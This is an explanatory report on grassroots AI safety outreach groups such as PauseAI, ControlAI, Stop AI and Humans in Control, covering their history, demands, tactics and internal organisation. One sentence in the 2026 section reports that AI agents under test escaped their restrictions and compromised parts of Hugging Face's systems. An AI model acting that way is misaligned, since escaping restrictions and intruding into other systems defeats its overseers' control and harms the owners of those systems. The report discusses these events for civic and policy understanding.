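# Grassroots AI safety outreach groups: who they are, how they are organised and how to judge their impact

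## What is a grassroots AI safety outreach group, and where did these groups come from?

A grassroots AI safety outreach group is a mostly volunteer organisation that tries to persuade the public and politicians that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous and that governments should slow, pause or regulate its development. Members hand out leaflets, write to legislators, give talks and hold protests. One of the best known groups, PauseAI, started in the Netherlands in 2023. Its British branch led hundreds of protesters through London in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

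### What the groups fear, and why some want a pause

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and they understand only part of what results. Advocates worry about what will happen once the systems outperform people at nearly everything. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez said the point of no return comes when companies have models that are smarter than people in every way, that do not do what people want, and that nobody can control or switch off. The worst outcomes, human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, are called existential risks.

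A pause is a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, usually by treaty and until developers meet stated conditions. Existing AI products would stay in use. The case for a pause starts from competition. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and governments fear falling behind other countries, so even developers who take the danger seriously keep going. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes treat this as a coordination problem and propose a treaty that binds everyone at once.

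People who fear the dangers of AI do not all agree on what to do about them. A reporter for Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) attended a picnic in the city where one protest organiser called for a complete stop to advanced AI development. A researcher at a software company put more trust in better cybersecurity, though she backed international cooperation to slow the AI race. Another guest wanted heavy regulation and legal liability for harms.

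### Outreach, field-building and lobbying

Outreach is work meant to inform, persuade or mobilise people outside the AI safety profession. Field-building is recruiting and training people to work professionally on AI safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects*, for instance, include workshops, competitions and fellowships for researchers.

A university reading group can be field-building or outreach, depending on what its organisers want it to achieve. Suppose ten students meet each week to read papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. The group is field-building if the organisers hope that two of the ten will become safety researchers, and outreach if they hope that members will talk to their families and write to their legislators. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, includes university organising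 in its topic page *Building the field of AI safety*.

Professional lobbying, in which paid staff press lawmakers for particular policies, also overlaps with outreach. ControlAI, for example, is a campaign organisation whose staff brief legislators, but it also gives the public template letters to send. Da Rui and Fournes class it with the policy organisations that work inside institutions. One way to decide such cases is to ask what would remain if all the volunteers left. ControlAI's staff could still brief legislators, so it is a professional campaign that does some outreach, whereas a network of local chapters would mostly cease to exist.

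A grassroots group depends largely on unpaid members or local chapters for its activity. It can also have paid staff, whoever funds them. Pull The Plug, a British campaign for citizens' assemblies on AI, calls itself a grassroots movement on its *About Us* page, which also introduces a content lead, a fundraising lead and a tech lead. The label alone doesn't show whether the campaign is grassroots, because that depends on how much of the work its members do.

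### Terms for judging a campaign

A group's theory of change is the chain of steps by which it expects its work to achieve its goal. For example, parents who want a pedestrian crossing outside a school might expect their leaflets to prompt residents to write to the council, which would make councillors worry about votes and lead the council to pay for a crossing. The parents' outputs are the things they do, such as distributing 500 leaflets and holding three public meetings. The outcome is what changes as a result, if anything, such as the council building the crossing.

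Now suppose the crossing is built. If the council had already put it in next year's budget after an accident, the parents brought it forward by a year at most. Their counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. This is much harder to measure than the number of leaflets, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with others, regardless of which side they take. Almost every resident may favour a pedestrian crossing and still vote on rubbish collection. On AI, the gap between opinion and salience is wide. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger thezvi, reports American polling by David Shor from autumn 2026, in which 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The same voters ranked AI 22nd of 39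 issues by importance, even after a week in which its salience had risen as much as in the whole previous year. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* assumes that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully but don't treat it as a priority. On that view, a group that gets worried people to speak up may achieve more than one that converts sceptics.

Arguments about tactics also use the terms "radical flank effect" and "astroturfing". The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, of a movement's most radical groups on support for its moderate ones. If one of the parents lies down in the road, for example, the council may find the others reasonable by comparison, or it may come to distrust them all. Astroturfing means presenting a paid or centrally directed campaign as spontaneous public support, as would happen if a paving contractor secretly paid for the leaflets.

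### Researchers and employees came first

For most of its history, the AI safety field did not campaign on the streets. It grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and it stayed small for a long time. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Those researchers mostly sought change through jobs and contacts in companies and government. Activists call this the inside game, and they call public pressure on the same institutions the outside game.

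There was some activism, but it came from people who built or studied AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveys this activism from 2013 to 2019 and defines it broadly, to include private talks with decision-makers as well as open letters, boycotts and strikes. One campaign sought an international ban on autonomous weapons, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed an open letter of July 2015 in support. Another campaign took place inside Google, whose work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, became public in March 2018. In April, 3,000 employees signed a letter against the project, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

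Belfield offered two explanations for such successes. First, AI researchers formed what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts with shared beliefs and a common policy aim, and governments listened to them while the terms of debate were still open. Second, they were hard to replace, and employers had reason to take their threats to quit seriously. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and in a small British survey 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers overall.

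Belfield chose his cases as illustrations, so they show that staff pressure can come before a corporate retreat but give little evidence of how often it fails. The weapons campaign put its subject on the diplomatic agenda but did not win a ban. Belfield also doubted that the conditions that gave researchers influence would last. More graduates would make each researcher easier to replace, a larger community might agree on less, and experts would have fewer openings to influence decisions as the issue became political. The later groups lack the leverage that comes from being hard to replace, because their members have votes and some spare time but no scarce skill to withhold from an AI company.

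### The public phase opens in 2023

The demand for a pause reached a mass audience through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to audit compliance. The letter stated that other AI development could continue, and it cited human cloning as an example of a technology that society had already halted.

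The Decoder reported that Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter. The institute asked ordinary readers only to sign it, and its page eventually showed 31,810 signatures. The laboratories did not stop, and they went on to release more powerful models.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job on hold, according to the group's *About Us* page. Fortune (2026) traced its name to the open letter. PauseAI held its first protest at lunchtime on 23 May 2023, outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) said it chose Microsoft because of the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. It made two demands of governments, and of the European Union in particular: a summit on the risks of AI, and a pause until the world was sufficiently prepared.

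Six months later the British government did host an AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and PauseAI protested outside it. The timing is not evidence that the group's earlier protest made a difference. Many better-connected people were pressing governments on AI that spring, and a lunchtime protest in another country is unlikely to have caused the summit. The group's growth is easier to establish than its influence. By its own account, PauseAI coordinated protests across thirteen countries in May 2024.

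### Why some advocates turned outwards, and why others did not

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (late 2025) credits the inside game with results such as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the British AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. Safety researchers inside the companies had also secured computing power for alignment work. But President Trump rescinded the executive order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Critics also suspected that the companies were using their safety staff as cover while building ever more powerful models. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned decades earlier not to trust industry or let it set the narrative.

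In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured regulation. This gave advocates without such sums another reason to organise large numbers of people, which seemed to be the counterweight available to them. That reason has since become somewhat weaker. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the network had reported no new donations in its latest quarter, while committees on the safety side had become a major source of campaign money. However, those committees are professional political operations and need donors more than volunteers.

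The fullest argument for the outside game comes from da Rui and Fournes, who say that public pressure could make it safer for politicians to act. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who is convinced by an excellent briefing on AI risk but does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting, and no voter has ever written to her about the subject. A better briefing would not help, since she is already convinced, but six months of letters from constituents might. Da Rui and Fournes say they met a politician in this position at their Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

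The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence given here is one politician's remark, relayed by a group that was seeking funds at the time. A legislator who asks for more public support may mean it, or may be declining politely.

Those who prefer to influence policy from the inside doubt that a movement would keep asking for the right things. The policy writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, expects crude slogans to take over the movement and unworkable proposals to confuse the policy debate. He also fears that serious organisations would suffer from association with "perceived crackpot protesters". In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations, and he wants donors to fund a wider range of professional ones. People on both sides of the argument worry about polarisation. If one party adopts AI safety as its cause, the other may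 reject it, as happened with climate change in the United States.

The fear of guilt by association became concrete in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and, as Fortune reported, said he had never been a member.

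Much of the disagreement is about why politicians don't act. If they do not understand the risk, experts with good contacts are best placed to explain it, and a mass movement would be a distraction. But more experts will change little if politicians already understand the risk and see no reward for acting. Da Rui and Fournes want policy organisations to make the case and a movement to give politicians a reason to act on it. This works only as long as the movement does not damage the experts' credibility.

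### The surge of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups reached 681 in the week of his warning, according to *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* on the Croatian news site srednja.hr, citing the Guardian. These events made grassroots work urgent for some advocates. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argued that the window for slowing AI down is probably short and that too few people are acting on it.

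Insiders also gained more access to politicians in the same weeks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. In an interview that thezvi quoted, he described a Washington meeting, planned with one representative, at which about six members of Congress came through with urgent questions. Also in September, Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. According to thezvi, Casar came to the issue by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. The whole field was gaining attention in those months, so if a grassroots group grew and saw politicians move in its direction, its own contribution is unusually hard to pick out.

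## Which groups exist, and how do they differ in aim and audience?

In the first half of 2025, two volunteers who ran practice sessions for AI safety outreach listed six organisations that a newcomer could join: ControlAI, Encode, PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Collective Action for Existential Safety. They found ControlAI's theory of change the most convincing, but thought the group was not yet ready to take in many volunteers. They considered PauseAI the best equipped to absorb new members. These judgements were early, made when ControlAI's plan was still a pilot campaign of cold emails to British parliamentarians. The two volunteers were also close to the groups, and held some of their own sessions on PauseAI's chat server.

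By late 2026 a newcomer had many more groups to choose from. Gates assembled a roundup of them that November, but the organisations wrote most of the summaries themselves and nobody independently verified their claims. Gates, who also founded a grassroots group called Humans in Control, notes that listing an organisation does not mean endorsing it or its tactics. The roundup is useful for finding out which groups exist and what each wants, but it is weak evidence of their size, because a tiny group can write as confident a summary as a large one. The groups' own websites, which are the main source on several of the newer groups, have the same weakness.

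Gates argues that grassroots work is still not covered and that few people in AI safety realise this. Gates could be right even if the list of groups is long, provided most of them are small.

### Groups that campaign mainly on catastrophe

PauseAI is a network of local organisations coordinated by an international body. Joep Meindertsma led that body in November 2025, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. In early 2026, Maxime Fournes addressed members of the European Parliament as its chief executive. PauseAI asks for a pause on the principle, stated by da Rui and Fournes, that nobody should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until people know how to keep it safe and under control.

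PauseAI's members write to politicians, run street stalls, hand out leaflets and hold protests, and the group gives small grants for volunteers' own projects. Anyone can join through the chat server or a local group. PauseAI has used its website to announce a demonstration at the European Parliament and to ask supporters to email policymakers before a summit of world leaders in India. It also published a letter in which British parliamentarians called on Google DeepMind to honour its safety commitments. Its audience therefore includes company executives as well as lawmakers and the public.

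The national chapters vary in size. In June 2025, PauseAI UK, then led by the AI safety researcher Joseph Miller, ran the first PauseCon, a training conference in London for about 60 volunteers from around the world. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, a volunteer in a much smaller chapter said the chapter's main activity was emailing members of parliament. Members share sample emails and compare the replies. A newcomer can take an experienced volunteer along to a first meeting with a politician, or send one instead.

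PauseAI does more than protest. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, written by a participant, describes lobbying training, outreach at festivals and organisers who kept following up with their representatives. The participant found the group's strategy more reasonable than expected and became more supportive of it. People who travel to an activist conference are probably already sympathetic, so this account is better evidence of what the volunteers do than of how they come across to strangers.

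PauseAI US is separate from the international organisation but makes the same basic demand. It puts more weight on contacts in Washington and on protests at AI companies. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, led it in 2025. In September 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that the two organisations had recently "split acrimoniously". The blog's author sided with the international organisation and suggested that American readers ask it about its plans for the United States, put up with the flaws of PauseAI US, or join a smaller group, Stop the AI Race.

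Stop the AI Race campaigns against the competition between AI developers. Transformer covered the protest it held outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. A protest there reaches the company's executives and staff as well as passers-by. The group shares most of its aims and audience with PauseAI US, and an American who wants to protest against frontier AI might choose between them for personal reasons as much as for policy.

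Stop AI's tactics differ more from those of the other groups. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024, and it grew out of the social media hashtag "No AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most mental work). According to PauseAI, they started Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Its protesters have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter joined a hunger strike outside AI companies in September 2025.

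Stop AI has also confronted other people who worry about AI. Transformer reported that one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference to insult a speaker with ties to Anthropic, and that another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio. In November 2025 Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague, and that it had warned the authorities and AI companies about him. PauseAI US responded that it had never worked with Stop AI, but PauseAI had organised a protest with the man the year before. The groups are less separate than their statements suggest, because the same few people tend to know one another and move between them.

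ControlAI wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. It started in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, Connor Leahy's AI start-up. Its staff ask lawmakers for meetings, explain the risk and ask them to oppose superintelligence in public. ControlAI calls this approach the Direct Institutional Plan and began it with British parliamentarians. Its second audience is the public, which it reaches through advertising and online creators. In 2023 it hired a blimp to fly over the AI Safety Summit, but it doesn't hold demonstrations. Supporters can join its chat server, though staff run the main campaign.

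ControlAI is polite to politicians but not to the AI safety establishment. In explaining its Direct Institutional Plan, it devotes more than 500 words to criticising Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving. A group with moderate tactics can therefore still be on bad terms with the professionals who share its concerns.

Torchbearer Community helps volunteers carry out the same plan themselves. It trains them to approach lawmakers, journalists and civil servants about existential risk, and it has a local group in Wisconsin. Torchbearer's *Our impact* reports contact with hundreds of lawmakers in several countries and dozens of in-person meetings. It also reports that MicroCommit, an online tool Torchbearer built to make activism easier, has more than 1,500 users, and that 140,000 messages have gone to lawmakers "along with ControlAI". ControlAI's supporters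 probably sent a good part of these, since MicroCommit's users would otherwise have had to send more than 90 each on average.

Torchbearer also claims to have helped set up PauseAI Germany as a legal entity, so adding up the volunteers or meetings that each group reports may count some of them twice.

### Groups for which extinction is one worry among several

The British campaign Pull The Plug wants the government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out whatever they decide, rather than adopt a particular policy. Like a jury, an assembly is made up of ordinary people, who hear from experts and then reach a decision. The campaign says it will convene an assembly itself if ministers refuse. Pull The Plug may suit people who mainly resent how few people make decisions about AI. Those who are certain that frontier AI must stop have reason to prefer PauseAI, because an assembly might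 well reject a pause.

The campaign's worries include jobs, local communities, the environment and the power of American technology companies. It works at universities, plans demonstrations, trains people who want to take part and supports local campaigns against data centres. It describes itself as non-violent and says it is not against AI or technology. PauseAI supporters also objected to being called "anti-AI" when Transformer published its guide to the protest groups, and Transformer updated the article.

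Humans in Control tries to reach Americans far from the technology industry, especially parents, students and people in small cities and rural areas. Gates founded it in January 2026. On 10 August Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate organisation 350.org and has worked on presidential campaigns, became executive director. The group's three ground rules are that AI should help people and not replace them, that companies and governments should answer for harm, and that nobody should build AI that people cannot control. In the long run it wants a verifiable international agreement barring any company or country from developing superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

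In the nearer term, the group wants the winner of the 2028 presidential election to take meaningful executive action on AI in early 2029. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. The group is focusing on states that vote early in the presidential primaries, where volunteers can go to campaign events and ask candidates what they would do about AI. Its presentations connect familiar harms, such as scams, job losses and dangers to children, with the possibility that people lose control of future AI systems.

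Humans in Control acknowledges that people may care about present harms without wanting to organise around catastrophe, and that in-person organising may grow too slowly to matter in 2028. Its strategy also aims at decisions in 2029, so it can work only if there is still time to slow AI by then, and Gates believes the window for doing so is probably short. Humans in Control also supports efforts to win safeguards from the current administration, but it expects to have the most influence during the primaries.

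Irreplaceable, another American group, wants a freeze now. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people across the country to walk out on 20 October 2026. The appeal quotes AI company employees on the risk of extinction and also names lost jobs, stolen creative work, surveillance and climate damage. Irreplaceable listed 18 partner organisations, including Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race, as well as groups that work mainly on other causes, such as Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United.

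Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations also filed a suit in San Francisco in November 2026 to stop five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from developing and releasing new models. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community at large. Phil Aroneanu, the fund's founder and director, said the freeze should last until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future". PauseAI's condition covers only safety and control, so a technical breakthrough could in principle satisfy PauseAI while Irreplaceable continued to campaign.

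David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, launched Evitable in the autumn of 2025 to inform the public about AI's risks to society as a whole and organise people to confront them. Earlier that year, the Center for AI Safety had hired John Sherman, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI laboratories the proper reaction to the risk. That autumn, within months of leaving, he started his own organisation to tell the general public about the risk of extinction from AI. His case shows that people whom professional organisations consider too outspoken can start their own groups.

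QuitGPT asks paying customers to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The other groups mostly approach these people as voters or potential volunteers.

Collective Action for Existential Safety, which was already on the 2025 list, addresses the dangers of nuclear weapons and synthetic biology as well as AI. Its website suggests more than 80 actions that individuals, organisations and countries could take against them. It suits people who are worried but have not decided where they could help, and it does not organise them around a single demand.

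### Students, religious believers and company staff

Some groups recruit from one part of the population. Encode organises high school and college students in local chapters, mainly in the United States, and works on all kinds of AI risk. It held a bipartisan event in support of laws against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people). It also co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most powerful models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Encode's members campaign for particular laws, so students who support regulation but think a pause goes too far can take part.

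Encode competes with other groups for students' time. Pull The Plug has a universities campaign, and Humans in Control is building a student programme. Youth organisations with broader agendas, such as Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow, joined Irreplaceable's walkout. University AI safety clubs recruit on the same campuses, often with research careers in mind.

Religious outreach depends more on existing institutions. The World Pause Coalition speaks specifically to Christians, but in much of the other activity, professional campaigners approach religious leaders. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira interviewed Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, a married couple with long experience in conservative politics who are trying to bring Republicans, parents and faith leaders into the cause. They also discussed the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the organisations that joined Irreplaceable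 Education Fund's lawsuit. Shapira doubted that small legislative steps and data centre protests would lead to action quickly enough. The Steinhausers replied that this work builds the coalition needed to regulate superintelligence.

Religious organisations have also endorsed joint statements. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed it. Endorsing a statement takes little effort, so it doesn't show that congregations or union branches are discussing AI or acting on it.

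People who work at AI companies have begun to organise too. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies agreed that they needed to "pace the frontier". Astral Codex Ten reported that some employees wanted to hold them to it. Pamela Mishkin had organised a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff across the major companies, and Cassie Pritchard was trying to form a labour union focused on safety. Like the Google staff who opposed Project Maven, these employees have leverage that outside volunteers lack. Both efforts were new, and their announcements are little evidence of how many colleagues will join.

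### Campaigns that ask only for a name

People can sign Team Human's pledge, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, without joining a local group. Online creators lead the pledge, which calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026. Team Human says its creators have more than 300 million subscribers. Many people follow several of those channels, so the number of individuals is smaller, but it is still far more than volunteers could reach with leaflets. Signing takes about a minute, and the campaign will have to find out how many signatories would do something that takes more effort.

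The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has tried to measure people's willingness to march in advance, by promising to hold a march on Washington if 100,000 people pledged to come. Under this arrangement, known as an assurance contract, nobody has to act until enough others have agreed to, which spares supporters the embarrassment of a nearly empty march. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, reports only a little over 1,000 commitments and complains that even people in AI safety had not signed. It also says that until recently PauseAI was the only major AI safety organisation its writer knew of that had done any coalition-building or activism. That overlooks Encode's work on legislation, but it shows how little such activity was visible to someone inside the field.

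Some alliances don't admit individual members. The Pro-Human AI Coalition unites more than 50 organisations on four continents and coordinates policy, messaging and technical projects. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Members of the public can subscribe to its newsletter but cannot join, so it is not a grassroots group, though it may become influential.

### Directories and first steps

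Newcomers can look for a group on AISafety.com, which runs a directory of communities, including local chapters, and a map of the wider field. The site has the equivalent of 1.25 salaried employees and otherwise depends on volunteers. Its *Volunteer projects* list gives each project's contact person and marks whether the project is active or needs someone to take it over. The status is useful because small volunteer projects often stop without an announcement.

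Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built AISafety.info with a team of volunteers as a single place to learn the subject. The 2025 overview deliberately left it out because the site explains AI safety to people who come looking for information and does not direct them towards outreach. AI Safety Quest offers free calls of 30 minutes to an hour, during which a volunteer suggests ways to help that suit the caller's skills.

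All three serve people who are already curious rather than persuading strangers, and much of what they recommend is field-building. They still affect which outreach groups grow, because someone who decides to act after reading the news will often search for a list and contact one of the first groups on it. An out-of-date directory can send that person to a group that no longer exists.

### Beyond Britain and the United States

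Outside the two countries where most of these organisations work, PauseAI is often the only group. Its German branch is a legal entity, and it has held events in Brussels since its first protest there in 2023. Its national chapters share advice and materials, so a new chapter can start with sample emails and leaflets that others have already used. Astral Codex Ten suggested that Americans who dislike how one group behaves switch to a rival, but people in a country whose only group is a small PauseAI chapter do not have that option.

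China has almost no independent groups of any kind in this field. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* (October 2026) attributes this more to a shortage of money than to a lack of concern. It describes capable people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time, though for most of them it remained something like a hobby. China has 539 billionaires by Forbes's count, and one or two of them could fund a whole field. However, the Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances, accept government supervision and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wants private donors to pay for services such as schools and health care, not to create independent centres of political organisation.

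ChinaTalk mostly covers research and professional work. A group that wanted to pressure the government through public protest would presumably face even tighter limits. This is a problem for every campaign that seeks a treaty. Letters from constituents may persuade British or American legislators, but a treaty would also need China's agreement. No comparable movement can form there, so the campaigns must hope that China's leaders will want an agreement for their own reasons.

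### Comparing the groups

The table below sorts the main groups along four dimensions. The first is what a group demands. Some groups only inform people, while others want regulation, a pause or a ban. Citizens' assemblies do not fit on that scale, because an assembly could choose any point on it. The second is the audience a group mainly tries to influence, which may differ from the people it recruits. Humans in Control, for instance, recruits parents to question presidential candidates.

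The third dimension is how confrontational a group's tactics are. They range from talks and meetings, through lawful protests and boycotts, to civil disobedience, which means deliberately breaking the law in public. The last column gives the range of a group's concerns, which affects whom it can work with and what would count as success. A group that cares only about extinction could accept a treaty that did nothing for artists or nurses, which would be hard for a group with wider concerns.

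| Group and main location | Demand | Main audience | Tactics | Is catastrophe the only concern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (international) | Pause by treaty | Public, lawmakers, company heads | Leaflets, letters, lawful protest | Mainly |
| PauseAI US (United States) | Pause by treaty | Lawmakers, AI companies, public | Lobbying, lawful protest | Mainly |
| Stop the AI Race (United States) | End to the race between developers | AI companies, public | Street protest | Mainly |
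| Stop AI (United States) | No AGI | AI companies, public | Civil disobedience | Mainly |
| ControlAI (Britain) | Ban on superintelligence | Lawmakers, then the public | Briefings, advertising, template letters | Yes |
| Torchbearer Community (United States and elsewhere) | Regulation against existential risk | Lawmakers, public | Meetings, letters, online tools | Yes |
| Collective Action for Existential Safety (international) | No single demand | People unsure how to help | Information | Yes, but from several technologies |
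| Encode (United States) | Regulation | Lawmakers, students | Work on bills, student chapters | No |
| Humans in Control (United States) | Safeguards, then a treaty on superintelligence | Voters, presidential candidates | Talks, questions to candidates | No |
| Irreplaceable (United States) | Freeze | Public, courts | Walkout, petition, lawsuit | No |
| Evitable (United States) | Public action on large-scale risks | Public | Information, organising | Focus on society-wide risks |
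| Pull The Plug (Britain) | Binding citizens' assemblies | Government, public, students | Demonstrations, campus campaigns | No |

The entries are simplified, since a chapter may behave quite differently from its parent organisation, and "mainly" in the last column covers some variety. For example, PauseAI's members all support a pause, but one protester at the London march in November 2026 told the Anadolu news agency, as Yeni Şafak reported, that he considered cybersecurity a serious issue separate from the danger he had come to protest about.

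The most common combination of aim and audience is a demand to stop or pause frontier AI, addressed to the American public through lawful protest. PauseAI US, Stop the AI Race and Irreplaceable all do this, and Evitable and Humans in Control joined them in part by becoming partners in the October walkout. PauseAI US was not on Irreplaceable's list of partners. Writing to lawmakers about extinction is nearly as common. ControlAI, Torchbearer and the PauseAI chapters all help volunteers do it. Some overlap is useful, because a legislator should hear from more than one constituent. But a legislator who gets similar template letters from three organisations may conclude that a single campaign is behind them.

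Other aims, tactics and audiences have only one group or none. Only Pull The Plug makes citizens' assemblies its central demand, and only Stop AI makes civil disobedience its main tactic. Adults who want strict regulation without a pause have few local groups to join. The guest at the San Francisco picnic who wanted legal liability for AI companies would be too old for most of Encode's chapters, and Humans in Control has a more distant goal, a treaty. American conservatives can find professionals who share their outlook, such as the Steinhausers, but the partners in the largest joint action of 2026 came mostly from the left.

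Company employees are another audience that few volunteers try to persuade directly. Protesters gather outside their offices, but it is hard to have a conversation there, and Stop AI's methods have given some staff reason to feel threatened. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff may do better because its members are their colleagues. An outside group that tried to persuade them might achieve little, since engineers can learn about the risks from people who know the systems far better than volunteers do.

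Gaps therefore need an explanation before anyone starts a group to fill them. Chinese law explains one, and the risk of arrest probably explains why few groups practise civil disobedience. The shortage of local groups for adults who want regulation is harder to explain, because many voters appear to hold that view. Perhaps moderate demands don't inspire people to give up their evenings, or perhaps the founders of most groups came from circles that worry about extinction and built organisations for people like themselves.

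## How does a volunteer group run, and who joins it?

PauseAI is easier for outsiders to study than most groups because it puts many of its working documents online, including a sample meeting agenda. These documents describe how PauseAI is meant to work. Volunteers' accounts, several of them posted as comments under da Rui and Fournes's mid-2026 funding appeal, give some idea of how it works in practice.

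### Who decides what in PauseAI

PauseAI has an international organisation, PauseAI Global, as well as national groups, project teams and local communities. PauseAI Global sets the common mission and public positions and coordinates campaigns across countries. Until the end of 2025 about twenty people shared its leadership, and different leaders attended each meeting. Da Rui and Fournes report that a small paid executive team has taken over. Fournes heads the team and answers to a board that includes the founder, Joep Meindertsma. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders can give their views through an advisory council, but the executive team makes the decisions.

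National groups choose their own strategy, events and lobbying targets. PauseAI expects them to follow the general strategy and adapt it to their country, according to its guide for national groups. In return, PauseAI gives them leaflets, coaching, small grants and help with new volunteers. Volunteers run most of these groups, but PauseAI France has its own staff and more than a hundred paying members.

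A charter adopted in the first half of 2026 limits what PauseAI chapters can do. Each chapter accepts a mission statement, a code of conduct and a set of public positions, which it may add to but not contradict. It uses the PauseAI name under a licence that PauseAI Global can revoke. PauseAI Global also planned to take control of the web domains and social media channels that chapters depend on, so that it could withdraw them too. A chapter could focus on its own parliament for a year without holding a protest, but it could not keep the name if it dropped the demand for a pause.

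Project teams do specific tasks for PauseAI Global, such as maintaining its software. Each team has a leader and a document that sets out its responsibilities, according to PauseAI's description of the organisation. Volunteers can join a team from anywhere, which helps people who live far from a local group.

Local communities decide on their own meetings and events but pass requests from regional media to the national group. In Britain, their three main jobs are giving a standard talk on AI risk, meeting their members of parliament, and bringing people to protests. Many are fragile, and Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that some new groups ended because one or two people became busy or moved away.

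The German chapter tries to prevent this. A full-time volunteer helps someone who wants to lead a local group plan the first event, then travels to the city and hands out leaflets with the newcomers. The group then joins a monthly call with other local groups, and the national chapter promises to keep it going if its leader leaves. This takes a lot of one person's time, and a chapter without a full-time volunteer would struggle to do the same.

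### From sign-up to leading a group

A new volunteer signs up on PauseAI's website or on Discord, the chat platform where the group does most of its coordinating. Someone from the onboarding team then invites them to a one-to-one call and suggests that they join a local group, start one or work in a project team.

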